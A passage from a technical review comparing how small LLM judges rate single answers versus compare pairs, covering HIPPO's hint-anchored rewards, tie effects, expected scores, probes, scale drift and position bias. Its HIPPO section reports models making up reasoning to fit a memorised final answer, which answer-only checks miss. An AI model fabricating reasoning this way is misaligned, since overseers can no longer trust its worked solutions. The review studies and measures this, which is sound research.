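RankNet can't explain the whole gap, because it has to learn from the judge's verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the human markers on 76.6% of the TOEFL pairs in which one essay had a higher grade, so its comparisons contained useful information, while its single grades contained almost none. Comparing 5,000 pairs in both orders also takes 10,000 calls to the judge, at least nine times as many as rating the 1,100 test essays once each.

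### Using flawed solutions as anchors

A judge can compare every answer with one that is likely to be flawed, instead of comparing the answers with each other. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (Lin, Zhang and Feng, 2026) uses this method to solve a problem in training models to reason. Developers often reuse maths and medical questions from a model's earlier training, so the model may remember the final answer and make up reasoning to fit it. A program that checks only the final answer can't detect this.

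Their method, HIPPO (Hint-Injected Pairwise Policy Optimization), has four steps for each question:

1. The policy writes eight solutions in the ordinary way.
2. It writes eight more with the correct final answer in its prompt. This hint encourages it to work backwards from the answer, as a model that remembers the answer might.
3. A judge with 4 billion parameters compares each ordinary solution that reached the right answer with the hinted solutions. It sees each pair in both orders, and the program averages the two verdicts.
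4. A solution that wins more than half of its comparisons earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0. This reward has a weight of 0.25, next to 1.0 for a correct answer and 1.0 for the right format.

The hinted solutions serve as anchors, though the policy generates new ones for each question throughout training. HIPPO therefore needs an answer key and can't be used directly for essays or advice.

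The mathematical argument for HIPPO starts from the wish to make the policy's solutions as different as possible from hinted ones. A standard measure of that difference is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Maximising it directly would be unstable, so Lin and colleagues use the win rate w against hinted solutions instead. If the policy wrote exactly like the hinted version of itself, w would be 1/2. A higher win rate guarantees that

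KL divergence ≥ 2(w − 1/2)².

A win rate of 0.8, for example, guarantees a divergence of at least 0.18. This bound shows only that the two kinds of solution differ. Whether the policy's solutions are better depends on whether the judge prefers good reasoning.

According to the theory, an all-or-nothing reward should also work better than the raw win rate. In a test on medical questions, the policy reached 61.7% accuracy with the all-or-nothing reward and 58.3% with the raw win rate.

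### Three judges, two formats

Lin and colleagues tested three small judges on solutions that reached the right answer, with and without a hint. The correct labels came from Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, which scored each solution on several criteria, including factual knowledge, logic and unsupported claims. A solution counted as good only if it passed them all.

| Judge | Rating: accuracy | Comparing: AUROC | Comparing: precision at rank one |
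| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.8% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.9% | 73.2% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.2% | 78.4% | 84.7% |

The researchers conclude that weak models guess almost at random when they rate but are reliable when they compare. The table doesn't fully support this, because it uses a different measure for each format. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on where the judge sets the cutoff between good and bad. Precision at rank one is easier still, since the judge only has to rank a good solution first out of eight.

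A rough calculation shows how much a judge's result depends on the measure. Suppose half of the solutions are good, and the judge's scores for good and bad solutions follow two bell curves of equal width. If its AUROC is 75%, it can get at most about 68% of pass-or-fail verdicts right, but given four good and four bad solutions, it will rank a good one first about 83% of the time.

On these assumptions, the AUROCs in the table correspond to pass-or-fail accuracies of about 63%, 67% and 71%. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would still be 10 and 13 points more accurate when comparing than when rating, while Qwen3-4B would be about seven points less accurate. The figures depend on how many of the solutions were good, but nothing in the experiment suggests that Qwen3-4B compares better than it rates.

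Another weakness is that accuracy measures how often a small judge agreed with Gemini's labels, some of which may be wrong. Gemini also produced these labels by rating solutions one at a time, so the experiment relies on a large model's ratings to measure how well comparing works.

The anchors also make the comparisons easier than most. In a separate test, the scores of good and bad solutions were further apart when the judge compared them with hinted solutions than when it compared ordinary solutions with each other. Lin and colleagues suggest that hinted solutions tend to have several faults at once, so a judge needs to detect only one of them. Their figures support this only weakly. For each pair of criteria, they measured how often a solution passed both or failed both, and this was 0 to 0.12 higher for hinted solutions than for solutions from ordinary reinforcement learning. A fairer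 test of the two formats would also show a hinted solution to the judge that gives ratings.

The researchers also report that anchors led to fewer cycles in the judge's preferences, but part of that improvement comes from how they counted. The judge decided all three comparisons in each group of three solutions without anchors, but only two with them. The researchers settled the third by checking which solution had the higher win rate against the hinted ones. Those win rates already reflect the judge's other verdicts, so contradictions become less likely regardless of how good the judge is.

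### What the anchors did in training

To test HIPPO in training, Lin and colleagues first created the problem it is meant to solve. They chose about 5,000 maths questions and 5,000 medical questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly no more than half the time. They trained the model on the final answers, with worked reasoning for only 20% of the questions, and then ran reinforcement learning on the same questions. The table shows average accuracy on five tests for the maths model and six for the medical model.

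| Training | Maths and general reasoning | Medicine and biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Reward for correct answers, no judge | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| Pointwise ratings | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| Comparisons among the policy's own solutions | 53.4% | 49.9% |
| Comparisons by a judge that sees a reference solution | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| HIPPO | 55.5% | 55.4% |

HIPPO beat pointwise ratings by 2.7 points in maths and 7.6 in medicine, but most of this lead came from the anchors. Ordinary comparisons beat ratings by only 0.6 and 2.1 points, and HIPPO beat ordinary comparisons by 2.1 and 5.5. This split is approximate, since the methods also differ in other details. Switching from ratings to ordinary comparisons wasn't enough to make the judge useful, as both did worse than having no judge.

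The researchers say ratings did poorly because small models can't rate. That would make sense for a judge like Llama-3.1-8B, but not for Qwen3-4B, which agreed with Gemini on 78.2% of its ratings.

HIPPO's lead over training without a judge was smaller, at 1.5 points in maths and 2.4 in medicine. Most of the medical gain came from two narrow sets of questions, on genetics (7.8 points) and molecular biology (4.0). On the other four medical tests, the difference ranged from −0.7 to 1.9 points. The researchers report one figure for each method and no spread across repeated runs, so some of these differences could be noise. The training was also set up to produce made-up reasoning, which hinted anchors help a judge to detect, so the anchors may help less with a policy that has other faults.

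In a repeat of the experiment with Qwen3-4B as the policy, HIPPO raised accuracy from 44.9% to 61.3% in maths and from 55.2% to 61.7% in medicine. But the only baseline was the model before reinforcement learning, so these results don't show whether comparing was better than rating.

### The same models on the same pairs

The fairest test of the two formats would use the same models, pairs of answers and measure for both. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) come close in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They tested 11 open models on 1,385 pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. Eight of the models have at most 14 billion parameters, and the other three have 27 to 72 billion.

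In one experiment, each model saw both answers and chose one, and the researchers averaged the results over both orders of the answers. In another, each model rated the answers separately from 1 to 5, and the higher-rated answer counted as its choice. The table gives the average accuracy of the 11 models.

| Test set | Rating | Comparing | Lead for comparing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMBar-Natural: following instructions | 77.8% | 83.1% | 5.3 |
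| LLMBar-Adversarial: worse answer written to look good | 65.0% | 61.7% | −3.3 |
| MTBench: conversations | 68.4% | 74.6% | 6.2 |
| InstruSum: summaries written to instructions | 60.8% | 70.2% | 9.4 |
| HREF: various writing and question tasks | 67.2% | 72.0% | 4.8 |
| Average | 67.8% | 72.3% | 4.5 |

Comparing was better than rating on four of the five sets, but its average lead was only 4.5 points. Even this may be too high, because two answers often get the same rating on a five-point scale, and Shi and colleagues don't say how they counted such ties. If they counted every tie as a full error instead of half an error, ties on 9% of the pairs would account for the whole lead.

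Rating was more accurate than comparing on the adversarial set, where the worse answer fails to follow the instruction but has an engaging tone or neat formatting. These features may mislead the judge more when it sees a plainer answer alongside. A mixed method, in which the judge wrote down each answer's faults separately and then compared the two answers, was more accurate than either format on this set, at 71.5%.

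Giving the judges a good reference answer improved accuracy more than having them compare answers instead of rating them. With an answer written by GPT-4o and instructions for using it, their accuracy rose to 73.6% for rating and 79.1% for comparing. Rating with a reference was slightly more accurate than comparing without one.

The choice of model mattered even more. Among the eight small models, comparison accuracy ranged from 47.0% (no better than guessing) for Mistral-7B to 81.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers report ratings only as an average over all 11 models, so it is unclear whether the small models gained more from comparing than the large ones did.

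Comparing seems to help language models in general, and small judges may have no special need for it. GPT-4o was right on 86.9% of pairs when it compared, while GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 averaged 80.0% when they rated. The two figures cover different sets of models, but the gap of about seven points is at least as large as the gap for open models.

### Does it depend on what the judge is looking for?

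Comparing may help more with some qualities than with others. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* with two open judges, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B. Both are too large to count as small, but the researchers preregistered the test, recording their plan in advance.

The study used 300 requests for advice, with six replies to each. Two scales described each reply's approach. One measured how comforting or challenging the reply was, from −1 to 1, and the other measured how far it supported a realistic view and the advice seeker's own choices, from −2 to 2. The judges either scored each reply separately on these scales or compared it with a human-written reply that served as an anchor.

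The researchers then checked how closely the two judges agreed about the six replies to each situation. The correlation was 0.36 for separate scores and 0.71 for comparisons. Repeating a judgment and averaging the results makes it more reliable. If one judgment has reliability r, the average of k judgments has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

To reach 0.8, a judge would need about seven separate scores per reply but only 1.6 comparisons on average. Agreement between judges doesn't prove they are right, since they may share a bias. But comparisons also matched people's majority preferences more often, 73% of the time against 63% to 69% for separate scores.

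Ratings worked much better for the overall quality of the advice. The judges scored tone, understanding of the situation, truthfulness, potential harm and unnecessary length, each from 1 to 7. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.59 across replies from one model and 0.78 across replies from different models. Kumar and colleagues considered this reliable enough for training. They didn't report an equivalent figure for comparisons of quality, so comparisons might have worked even better.

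The scales may explain part of the difference. A three-point scale for comfort gives many of the six replies the same score, even if one is clearly warmer than another. An average of five seven-point ratings can take 31 values, so ties are much rarer, and averaging partly cancels errors in the separate ratings. One would have to test quality and tone on equally fine scales before concluding that ratings suit quality and comparisons suit tone.

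More reliable verdicts also made little difference in training. The researchers used GRPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters, with Gemma as the judge, to match the approach of the human reply. They measured how often the model's replies took that approach, or a constructive version of it where the human reply was cynical or too indulgent. The share was 23.6% before training, 30.1% after training with separate scores and 32.2% after training with comparisons. Results varied by about 1.5 points between repeated runs, so the 2.1-point difference between the two methods could be chance. Random errors may largely average out over the thousands of verdicts used in training, as they did when Llama 2 rated podcast summaries.

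## Why do small models struggle with absolute scores?

Small judges often give the same score to answers of different quality, and their scores change with the scale and the wording of the prompt. Part of the problem comes from how researchers read the score. In some tests, using the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the model's probability for each, closes the whole gap between rating and comparing. In other tests much of the gap remains, and its cause is less clear. Large models have most of these problems too.

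### Scores bunch on a few values

Judges use only a few of the scores available to them. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges, including the small Qwen3.5-9B, assess 15,406 answers. On a 0-to-100 scale, Qwen's scores were multiples of five 95.9% of the time. To measure how much of a scale a judge uses, the researchers divided 1 by the probability that two random answers get the same score, so a judge that used ten scores equally often would get 10. Qwen got 9.9 on the 0-to-100 scale, 3.3 on a 1-to-5 scale, and 2.0 when it could only accept or reject.

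Bunched scores cause ties, which matter when the judge has to pick the best of several answers. Each prompt had about four answers, and at least two tied for Qwen's top score on 40% of prompts with the 0-to-100 scale, 64% with the 1-to-5 scale and 77% with accept or reject. With ties broken at random, Qwen's pick was one that GPT-4 had also rated best 61.6% of the time with the 0-to-100 scale, 57.2% with the 1-to-5 scale and 50.5% with accept or reject, compared with 35.7% for a random pick.

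In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open judges on pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts. They found that scores cluster near the top of the scale, and suggest that most answers look good when a judge sees them alone. The table shows how often the judges' 1-to-5 ratings put a pair in the same order as GPT-4 did.

| Judge | Right order | Tied | Wrong order | Right order, leaving out ties |
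| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prometheus, 7 billion | 20.6% | 60.3% | 19.1% | 52% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 32.5% | 42.8% | 24.7% | 57% |
| Selene, 8 billion | 23.3% | 58.9% | 17.8% | 57% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 40.9% | 47.1% | 12.0% | 77% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 29.4% | 62.2% | 8.4% | 78% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 87% |
| Selene, 70 billion | 50.0% | 43.8% | 6.2% | 89% |

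The judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters did little better than guessing even when their two scores differed. These judges include Prometheus and Selene, which their developers trained specifically to judge. Ties alone can't explain why small judges rate badly, because the two largest judges in the table also tied on more than 40% of pairs.

A finer scale didn't help the smaller Llama much. With scores from 1 to 10, it gave equal scores to only 22.9% of pairs, but the share it ordered correctly rose by 10.1 points and the share it ordered incorrectly rose by 9.8. For the larger Llama, the correct share rose by 11.1 points and the incorrect share by only 4.3. These figures may make small judges look worse than they are, because the researchers drew each score at random from the judge's probabilities.

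### What the written score leaves out

Suppose a judge rates two answers from 1 to 10 and assigns these probabilities:

| | "6" | "7" | "8" | "9" | Most probable score | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 8 | 7.6 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 8 | 8.1 |

If the judge writes the most probable score, both answers get "8" and tie. If a program draws the scores at random, B scores higher 48.5% of the time, A scores higher 19.5%, and they tie 32%. B always ranks higher if the expected scores are compared.

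*TrustJudge* (2025) proves that two answers can tie on a judge's most probable score but differ on its expected score. It describes the information lost in such ties as a primary source of conflict between a judge's ratings and its comparisons. The proof doesn't establish how often this loss happens or whether the preference hidden by the tie is correct.

When Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B rate answers from 1 to 9 without writing out its reasoning, the most probable scores tied on 35% of pairs. The expected scores picked the better answer in 69% of those pairs. A tie counts as half correct, so using expected scores should raise accuracy by about 0.35 × (69 − 50) = 6.7 percentage points. Accuracy actually rose 7.1 points, from 72.2% to 79.3%, so breaking ties accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Letting the judge choose from 99 scores instead of nine barely changed the accuracy of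 the most probable score (72.0%), because the judge still tied on 24% of pairs.

Averaging over the probabilities also helped when judges compared two answers or ranked a list. The next table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the better one is known. Each figure is the higher of two results, one with written reasoning and one without.

| Judge | Rating, most probable score | Rating, expected score | Comparing, most probable verdict | Comparing, averaged probabilities |
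| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 56.3% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 59.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.0% | 89.7% | 90.5% |

All three small judges did better at rating than at comparing, whichever way the researchers read the verdict. Only GPT-4o did better at comparing. This is the clearest evidence against a general rule that small models compare better than they rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge has to be fairly capable to make use of a second answer in its prompt. The small judges made up some of the difference when they saw both answers but scored each one instead of naming a winner. Llama reached 76.8% this way.

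### Does a 7 always mean the same thing?

Girrbach and colleagues also had each judge rate the same answer ten times. Individual ratings from Prometheus and the smaller Llama matched the judge's own most frequent score only 40% to 50% of the time, while those from the steadiest judges, with about 70 billion parameters, did so 70% to 80% of the time. This shows that small judges are less certain which score to give, but not that their standard changes, because scores drawn at random from the fixed probabilities in the worked example would also vary.

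A better test is to keep the answers and criteria the same and change only the range of allowed scores, as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*. In one experiment, judges scored answers to science and maths questions from 0 to 5 and again from 0.74 to 1.48. The researchers then converted both sets of scores to a 0-to-100 scale. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, 99.1% of the scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 88.0% for Gemma-3-4B and 15.7% for Qwen3-8B.

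Judges seem to give certain numbers often, whatever the scale. On a scale of 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum 78.9% of the time. On a scale of 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100. When it was told to give excellent answers the maximum, the share of maths scores that moved by more than 10 points when the scale changed fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On open-ended prompts, the same instruction reduced the share only from 97.1% to 71.6%. Switching between more common scales, from 0–5 to 0–10, also moved between 4.8% and 20.0% of GPT-5-mini's scores by more than 10 points, depending on the task. Kim and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear.

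A judge with an unstable scale can still rank answers sensibly. Gemma-3-4B had an AUROC of 0.875 for telling correct answers from wrong ones, not far below the 0.934 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Llama-3.1-8B was unstable and also ranked answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.696.

Judges also differ in how strict they are. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared judges with human markers on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest averaged 189 points below. The judges also compressed the scale, scoring the weakest fifth of essays an average of 62 points too high and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points too low.

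Random errors can also make scores look compressed, since an essay with a very high human score may have been marked too generously. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) accounted for this. The judges' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 points for each extra point in an essay's human score. A judge with as much random error as one human marker would show a rise of more than 0.50, so random error doesn't explain all of the compression.

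GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which cancels a judge's strictness if it is the same for every answer. It also divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes the effect of a judge squeezing its scores into a narrow range, as long as the whole scale is squeezed evenly. But GRPO can't separate answers that the judge gave the same score.

The best scale depends on what the scores are for. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges came closest to human scores on a scale of 0 to 5 and did worst on a scale of 0 to 10. In the experiment by Gondara and colleagues, the 0-to-100 scale was best for picking a good answer because it produced fewer ties.

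### Typos, line breaks and model size

Trivial edits to the judge's instructions can also change its ratings. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, added typos or line breaks, or replaced a few words with synonyms. They analysed the results with a model from educational testing, which separates the difficulty of an exam from the ability of the students. Here the instructions play the part of the exam and the answers play the part of the students. The probability that an answer gets a rating of at least k is

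P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k))),

where θ is the quality of the answer, β_k is the quality at which a rating of k or more becomes as likely as not, and α is how sharply ratings respond to quality. Each version of the instructions gets its own α and β_k, but an answer's θ stays the same. If a typo moves the thresholds, the judge's scale has drifted.

The researchers summarised this drift in one number and treated anything below 0.10 as acceptable. None of the seven judges met their standards on every quality they tested. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.06 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 0.60. Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models are steadier on text, but Qwen3-30B drifted less than Qwen3-235B on three of five qualities in one set of answers.

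Model size had no consistent effect on calibration, meaning how closely a judge's use of the ends of the scale matches people's. The measure is the difference in estimated quality between answers with the highest and lowest ratings, divided by the same difference for human ratings, so a ratio of 1 matches people. Most ratios were above 1, as expected if judges save extreme scores for extreme cases. Qwen3-30B was closer to people than Qwen3-235B on the coherence of answers (1.03 against 1.48), but further from them on the fluency of summaries (1.97 against 1.76).

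The smallest open judge in this study has 30 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for small judges. Kim and colleagues tested smaller ones and found that larger models are generally less sensitive to a change of scale, though not in every model family. Gemma-3 became less sensitive as it grew, with 51.6% of scores moving by more than 10 points at 27 billion parameters. But 94.0% of Llama-3.1's scores still moved that much at 70 billion parameters, and Qwen3 became slightly more sensitive as it grew, from 15.7% of scores at 8 billion to 21.0% at 32 billion.

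### A good correlation can hide bad choices

A judge's scores can correlate strongly with quality across prompts without showing which answer to a given prompt is better. In this invented example, a judge scores two answers to each of three prompts.

| Question | True quality of A and B | Judge's scores for A and B | Better answer | Judge's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 9 and 8 | 8 and 9 | A | B |
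| Medium | 6 and 5 | 5 and 6 | A | B |
| Hard | 3 and 2 | 2 and 3 | A | B |

Across all six answers, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.92 with true quality, yet the judge picks the worse answer every time. The correlation is high only because the judge gives higher scores to answers to easy questions, and those answers are better.

GPT-5's scores had a milder form of this fault in Landesberg's experiment. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variation in its scores and 81% in the reference labels. When choosing among four answers, GPT-5 achieved 21.0% of the improvement over a random pick that always choosing the best answer would give. Landesberg estimates that reaching 50% would take a correlation within prompts of about 0.42, compared with GPT-5's 0.27.

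Adding to the test answers that a model had written to be deliberately unhelpful raised the same judge's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. A benchmark with many obviously bad answers can therefore overstate how useful a judge will be in best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, where all the answers may come from one model.

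Recalibrating the scores didn't improve the judges' choices either. Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores to match the reference labels better while keeping the scores in the same order. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the highest-scoring answer stayed the same, so the judges still made the same choices.

Ties were a large part of GPT-5's problem. It used only about 20 different scores and tied on 66.5% of pairs of similar answers, while the reference labels tied on 16.1%. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, ratings achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement and comparisons 61.2%. On the 3,662 pairs where the ratings tied but the reference labels didn't, the comparisons were right 78.5% of the time when they picked a winner. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these answers apart, even though it gave them the same score. Landesberg didn't test expected scores, which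 might have broken many of the ties without any comparisons.

However, comparisons did worse than ratings for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 in a stricter test, where the judge compared every pair among four answers per prompt and Landesberg counted the tokens used.

### Is a better judgment hidden inside the model?

A model's token probabilities can show a preference that its written score doesn't, and the calculations that produce those probabilities may contain still more information about an answer's quality. Girrbach and colleagues tested this with probes, small classifiers that predict an answer's quality from the model's internal activity. They also asked the model whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. The table shows accuracy averaged over ten sets of pairs.

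| Judge | Written score, 1 to 10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prometheus, 7 billion | 66% | failed | failed | 73% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |

For Phi-4, the probe did no better than the expected score, so the token probabilities already held as much information as the probe could find. Prometheus didn't follow the instructions that the two probability methods need. Qwen3 did worse with expected scores, which the researchers attribute to poorly calibrated probabilities. Tokenization may be a simpler explanation. Qwen models split "10" into the tokens "1" and "0", so a judge about to write "10" puts its probability on "1", and the expected score would count an excellent answer as a terrible one. The 1-to-9 scale that Wang and colleagues used avoids this problem.

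A probe also learns from labelled examples, so its success doesn't prove that the judge itself used the information. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for more direct evidence by changing the internal activity of five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They gave each model pairs of inputs that deserved different ratings and traced which internal connections carried the difference. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the effect on the expected rating.

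Feldhus and colleagues then compared the connections that a model used for ratings from 1 to 5 with those it used for labels such as yes or no. The two formats shared a set of components in the middle and later layers, but relied on different components near the output. The researchers conclude that the model makes one underlying judgment, and that the final step of turning it into a particular label is fragile. This is good evidence for why two ways of rating the same input can disagree. It doesn't show why comparing two answers might work better than rating each one, because the researchers didn't contrast those formats.

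Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, found a limit to this explanation. They tested 50 open judges on pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts were right 45.6% of the time, while probes were right 84.6% of the time, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. But on two tasks where judges rated single answers against a rubric, the probes had no advantage, so a better way of reading the score would not have helped.

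A small model may also not understand an answer well enough to grade it. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models with up to 10 billion parameters were much worse at scoring than a large model, and attributed this mainly to the smaller models' limited capacity.

### How much of the gap remains?

Better rating methods close much more of the gap for some models than for others. In Liusie and colleagues' tests on summaries, expected scores with more detailed instructions closed the whole gap for Llama 2 7B but only 16% of it for FlanT5-3B. No gap remained for the small judges that Wang and colleagues tested.

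Rubrics help in some cases. Grading trait by trait closed 92% of Llama-3.1-8B's gap in rank correlation on the TOEFL essays, but a clear gap remained on the essays by American school students.

Reference answers don't close the gap, since they helped comparisons slightly more than ratings in the experiment by Shi and colleagues.

Models can give inaccurate marks even when they have a rubric and a reference solution, so vague criteria aren't the only obstacle to accurate scores. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four large models both aids and asked them to mark 224 solutions from high-school maths exams. The best model gave the same mark as a human expert 37.9% of the time, while two human markers agreed on 82% of a sample of 50 solutions. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro was wrong by at least two marks, the most common fault was giving partial credit that the rubric didn't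 allow. The models did better on solutions written by other models, where Gemini matched the expert 67.6% of the time. Inaccurate marks can still put solutions in the right order, though.

The remaining advantage of comparing is harder to explain for language models than for people. Thurstone's law explains the advantage for people by changes in mood that cancel out, but a judge model has no moods. Its weights are fixed, so any constant strictness affects separate ratings equally and also cancels when they are compared. Comparing must therefore help in another way, perhaps because one answer reveals what the other lacks, though this is only a conjecture. For example, a judge model might miss that a proof skips a case unless it is also given a second proof that covers it.

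## How far do position and length sway the verdict?

Showing a judge a second answer gives it a point of comparison but also introduces new sources of error. When the two answers swap places, some small judges change their verdict on more than half of pairs, and others on only about a fifth. Irrelevant changes of style also reverse comparisons about four times as often as ratings. This gap somewhat overstates the advantage of ratings, because a judge that gives most answers the same score has few verdicts to reverse.

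### Two measures of position bias

To measure position bias, researchers show the judge each pair of answers twice, swapping the order the second time. They count how often the judge picks the answer shown first, which should be 50% of the time because each answer is shown first once. They also count how often the judge reverses its verdict by picking the same position both times.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders:

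- On 50 pairs, it picks the better answer both times.
- On 10 pairs, it picks the worse answer both times.
- On 40 pairs, it picks whichever answer comes first, so it is right only when the better answer comes first.

This judge is right 90% of the time when the better answer comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second, for an average accuracy of 70%. It picks the first answer in 140 of the 200 verdicts (70%), and swapping the order changes which answer it prefers in 40% of the pairs. A benchmark that always listed the better answer first would measure its accuracy as 90%.

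A judge can give each place half the verdicts and still be unreliable. If it favoured first place on 20 of those 40 pairs and second place on the other 20, the shares would be equal, but swapping the order of the answers would still reverse the verdict on 40% of the pairs.

In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), a test of judges that compare speech recordings, the SpeechJudge model was on average 29.4 points more accurate when the correct recording came second than when it came first.

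### What the remedies can and can't repair

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of calls. In the example, averaging the written verdicts gives each answer half a point on the 40 pairs that reverse. Neither answer gains an unfair advantage, but accuracy stays at 70% because those pairs become ties.

Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders can recover a preference that its verdicts alone don't show. Suppose the judge gives the answer shown first a probability of 0.9 when it is the better one and 0.7 when it is the worse one. It picks the first answer in both orders, but the better answer gets 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, so it wins with an average of 0.6. If the first answer gets 0.8 in both orders, each answer averages 0.5 and there is no preference to recover.

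*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It counts a win only when the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and records every other pair as a tie. In the example, this leaves 60 pairs with a winner and 40 ties. The judge is right on 83% of the 60 pairs, which is higher than 70% only because the rule drops the pairs without a consistent verdict. The rule doesn't correct the 10 pairs where the judge was consistently wrong.

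Liusie and colleagues tried a third remedy, shifting the decision threshold. Normally the first answer wins if its probability is above 0.5. They moved this threshold until each position won half the time. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, a threshold of 0.8 gives the right verdict in both orders. The method requires access to the probabilities but no human labels. Once the threshold is set, the judge needs to see each pair in only one order.

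Shifting the threshold helped most where the bias was strongest. When FlanT5-11B compared summaries, it chose the one shown first only 13% to 26% of the time. The shift raised its accuracy from 61.6% to 66.2% on coherence and from 70.3% to 76.7% on consistency. FlanT5-3B was less biased, choosing the first summary 37% to 47% of the time, and gained only 1.2 points on coherence and 0.1 on consistency. The shift also improved rankings that already used both orders, because it broke many of the ties left by averaging. FlanT5-11B's average correlation with human scores rose from 0.45 to 0.49.

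A single threshold works only if the bias is roughly constant. One can write this assumption into the Bradley–Terry model by adding a term b for the advantage of first place:

P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_first − s_second + b))).

If being shown first adds b = 1 to an answer's log-odds of winning, the first of two equal answers wins 73% of the time. An answer that is stronger by 1 on the same scale wins 88% of the time when shown first and 50% when shown second. *DIAL* (2026) uses a model of this kind to separate the effect of order from the judges' real preferences. But if b changes with the task, an estimate from one task can't be used to correct the verdicts on another.

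### The favoured place changes with the task

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found that a judge's position bias can change direction between tasks. They had six judges, four of them small and open, compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality. When Ministral-3-3B's verdict depended on the order of the two texts, it favoured the first 89% of the time for school texts but only 2% of the time for essays. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 97% and 3%. A correction based on the school texts would have made both judges' verdicts on the essays worse. Gemma-3-4B, by contrast, favoured the first text on both tasks.

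The layout of the prompt is one possible cause of position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. None of the four is known to be both small and open. They placed the article either before or after the two summaries, and in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the second summary by 3.6 to 1 when the article came last, and the first by 52 to 1 when the article came first.

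The prompt's wording can also affect position bias. When Llama 2 7B compared the consistency of summaries, it chose the summary listed first in 17% of its verdicts with one prompt and 56% with another. The second prompt differed only in that it labelled the passage and asked which summary was more consistent "relative to the passage".

The same judge can favor the first answer in one experiment and the second in another. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 273 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders for only 27. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which used mostly general questions, the same model chose whichever answer came first in both orders on 22.1% of comparisons, and whichever came second on 6.7%. Anyone using a judge has to measure its bias with the prompt and task they plan to use.

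### Is position bias worse in small models?

Small models usually have more position bias than large ones from the same family. Mikhailov and colleagues tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges gave a verdict on each of five qualities, such as relevance and truthfulness, and could declare a tie. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | First place in both orders | Second place in both orders | Same verdict in both orders |
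| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 18.8% | 4.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 8.5% | 3.5% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 34.0% | 7.5% | 43.7% |
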